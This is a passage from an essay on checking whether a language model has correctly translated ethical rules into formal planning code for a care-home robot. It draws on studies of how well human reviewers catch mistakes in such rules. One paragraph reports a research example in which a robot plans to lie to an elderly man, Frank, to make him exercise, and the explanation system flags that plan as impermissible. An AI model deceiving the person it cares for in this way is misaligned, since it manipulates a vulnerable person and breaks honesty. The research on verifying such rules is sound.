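They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, listing each once. The incorrect assertion for this function kept duplicates, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion caught the mistake, whereas 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

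With this accuracy, a reviewer's approval would be weak evidence that a translation is correct. Suppose a language model translates 100 rules and gets 80 right. A reviewer as accurate as these programmers would approve about 59 of the correct translations and 10 of the wrong ones, so the share of correct translations would rise only from 80 per cent before review to 85 per cent among those approved. The reviewer would also reject about 21 correct translations.

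A carer might do better than this on rules about care, where a mistake could seem obviously absurd. But the programmers could at least read the language, and the more experienced ones did no better than the rest.

Ethical rules also contain wording that is easy to mistranslate. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a requirement for an aircraft's navigation system in which "unless" meant "until a condition occurs", but GPT-4o translated it as "not". To catch a similar mistake in a care robot's rules, the expert would have to notice that the code applies an exception only at the moment it occurs, even though the exception should end the duty from then on.

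Specialists overlook errors too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for finding the items that two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that an empty result would always satisfy it. Similarly, a robot that never leaves the hall satisfies every rule against entering bedrooms.

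One way to let an expert who doesn't know PDDL review the code is to translate it back into English. In *VeriPlan*, a system by Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), a language model turns the user's rules into formal logic and then back into ordinary language, and the user confirms that the meaning is unchanged. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) have the language model explain which part of the formula corresponds to each phrase of the requirement. They also discuss drawing the formula as a timeline.

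A carer can compare two English sentences, but if the language model leaves something out when it translates the code back into English, any sentence the carer approves will differ from the code the planner uses. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that this is a real danger. Most of the assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining them, and the rest had none. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw comments that omitted part of the condition were less accurate than those who saw exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comment.

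Splitting the work between two people may be safer. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who knew temporal logic. According to a later summary in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), they often made mistakes translating English into logic but tended to do well translating logic into English. An engineer could therefore explain aloud what the code does, without looking at the original rule, while the carer checks the explanation against the rule's intended purpose.

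### Predicting the plans

Siu and colleagues studied whether people can work out what a set of formal rules allows. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such rules as easy for people to interpret, none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

The 62 participants looked at starting positions in a game of capture the flag, played on a grid. Each position came with a set of rules for how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, meaning every permitted plan would win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50 per cent.

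Most of the errors were failures to notice that the rules allowed a losing plan, which is the more dangerous mistake. Participants usually missed such plans, though they usually recognised a valid set of rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A carer could similarly approve the rules after picturing a delivery that goes well.

Each participant judged rule sets in three formats: formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, though they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

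A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would help people check rules. Its 55 participants had to say whether a set of rules would always lead to a win. Some had to draw three winning routes before approving the rules, or one losing route before rejecting them. This roughly doubled their time, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Their accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for people who drew nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

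A grid game is very different from a care home, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures carry over to real robots. Principles2Plan also makes the expert's task easier. Siu's participants had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed, while the expert can run the planner, which takes a second, and look at the one plan it chose. However, the two plans on the last page show what the rules do in only one problem.

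### Trying the rules on several problems

The care robot example shows how much the choice of problem matters. As before, suppose a feature's rating is also its extra cost, and knocking and waiting costs 3 for a resident who dresses quickly and 6 for one who dresses slowly. The robot should knock if the resident is undressed and go straight in otherwise. The table shows what an optimal planner would do with the intended rule and with five faulty versions.

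| Rules in force | Undressed, dresses quickly | Dressed | Undressed, dresses slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule, rated 4 | Knocks | Goes straight in | Goes straight in |
| No rule | Goes straight in | Goes straight in | Goes straight in |
| Intended rule, rated 2 | Goes straight in | Goes straight in | Goes straight in |
| Every entry is an intrusion, rated 4 | Goes straight in | Goes straight in | Goes straight in |
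| Every entry without knocking is an intrusion, rated 4 | Knocks | Knocks | Goes straight in |
| Intended rule, rated 4, with `not` misplaced | Goes straight in | Goes straight in | Goes straight in |

If the expert tests only a problem with a dressed resident, four of the five faulty versions give the right plan. A problem with an undressed resident who dresses quickly exposes those four, but not the fifth, which is a rule against every entry without knocking. That rule makes the robot knock for a dressed resident too. A rule that penalizes every entry, even after a knock, fails to protect the resident. Knocking no longer avoids the penalty, so going straight in has a plan cost of 6 and knocking first has a plan cost of 9.

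The last column shows that the intended rule fails to protect the resident who dresses slowly. Raising the rating to 5 would not help, since going in would still cost only 7, compared with 8 for knocking first. The expert could keep adjusting the rating without solving the problem, because the rule needs a larger penalty or a ban.

Writing more problems can also expose gaps in the model, such as the lack of a predicate for a fall.

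Someone still has to think of the right problems. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that showing examples to domain experts helps them find errors but takes constant human involvement. TiCoder, a programming tool Lahiri helped develop, reduces the work by choosing the examples. A language model writes several versions of a program, and the tool looks for inputs on which they differ. It then asks the user whether a particular result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

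The same approach could work for ethical rules. Suppose a language model produces two translations of the bedroom rule. One forbids the robot to enter while the resident is undressed, and the other forbids it to be in the room at all then. Software could find a case where they differ, such as a robot that enters while the resident is dressed and then helps them undress. The carer would only have to say whether this is acceptable, which requires no knowledge of PDDL. Siu and colleagues likewise recommend asking people which of several specifications is right, because this avoids the tendency to approve whatever they are shown. If every translation contains the same mistake, though, comparing them won't reveal it.

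The expert may also want to know why the robot did not do something else. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers such questions. In its example, a robot looks after an elderly man called Frank. The robot can get him to exercise by begging him or by telling him the lie that its owners will scrap it if he stays unhealthy. When the robot plans to lie, a reviewer can ask why it did not beg. The system adds begging to the problem as a requirement, finds a new plan and compares the two. It reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the new plan is permissible because begging is not bad.

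This is more flexible than the last page of Principles2Plan, which only compares the plan with one made without ethical rules. A carer could ask why the robot did not fetch a nurse, as long as the domain includes that action. It is less clear that the contrast helps people understand the robot's principle. Half of the explanations in the 2022 study described the alternative as well as the chosen action, and they were not significantly better than the others. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves. That is plausible for a dilemma with two options, but less so for a plan with 20 steps.

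### What a rating means

Even an expert who understands every rule may not know how a numerical strictness setting affects its enforcement. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *U-Define* that earlier systems let users set a rule's strictness with a number, but users could not tell what a given value would do or which one to choose. *U-Define* replaces the number with two labels, hard and soft. A program checks the hard rules by formal methods, and a language model judges how well the plan respects the soft ones.

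Principles2Plan has no hard label and turns every rule into a cost. An expert who gives intrusion a 5 may reasonably but wrongly believe that they have forbidden it. Participants in the *U-Define* studies found the two labels useful and were more satisfied with the results, though this is better evidence of their impressions than of the plans' quality. Combining the two approaches would probably suit a care home best. The expert would first decide which rules the robot may never break, then rate only the others.

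### Who should set the priorities

Whoever enters the rating decides how long the robot should wait to protect a resident's privacy. An expert in elderly care is well placed to estimate how often residents are undressed at nine in the morning, or how much harm a late dose of medication would do. But this knowledge doesn't give them the authority to decide how much another adult's privacy matters, just as knowing the risks of an operation doesn't give a surgeon the authority to decide whether a patient has it.

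Leaving everything to the residents has problems too. Some of them have advanced dementia and cannot give a rating. The home has legal duties that a resident cannot waive. Many rules also affect several people at once. If the robot waits ten minutes outside one door, the person in the next room gets their medicine late.

Procedures for writing rules by hand usually involve both domain experts and stakeholders. De Sanctis and colleagues have both groups examine each basic rule, and repeat this until the rules no longer conflict. Calinescu and colleagues bring the relevant stakeholders back whenever a checking tool finds a problem. However, people can approve a set of rules that don't conflict with one another and still disagree about what matters most.

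Averaging the ratings would be a poor way to settle such disagreements. Suppose three residents rate intrusion at 5, 2 and 1. The average is about 2.7, so going straight in has a total penalty of 4.7 and knocking first has a penalty of 5. The robot would walk in on all three, including the one who gave the highest possible rating. The home already writes a new problem file for each visit, so it could include that resident's own rating instead of using one for the whole building. The robot would then knock for the first resident and go straight in for the other two.

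Residents could set the ratings for matters that mainly concern themselves, such as who sees them undressed. The expert would set the priorities for emergencies and for conflicts between residents, and a relative or legal representative could speak for residents who cannot speak for themselves. But people who depend on a home's staff may give low ratings to avoid seeming difficult. It would help if someone from outside the home asked them about a situation instead of a number: "Should the robot wait outside until you have dressed, even if your tablet comes a few minutes late?" The expert can then choose a penalty that makes the planner act as the resident answered.
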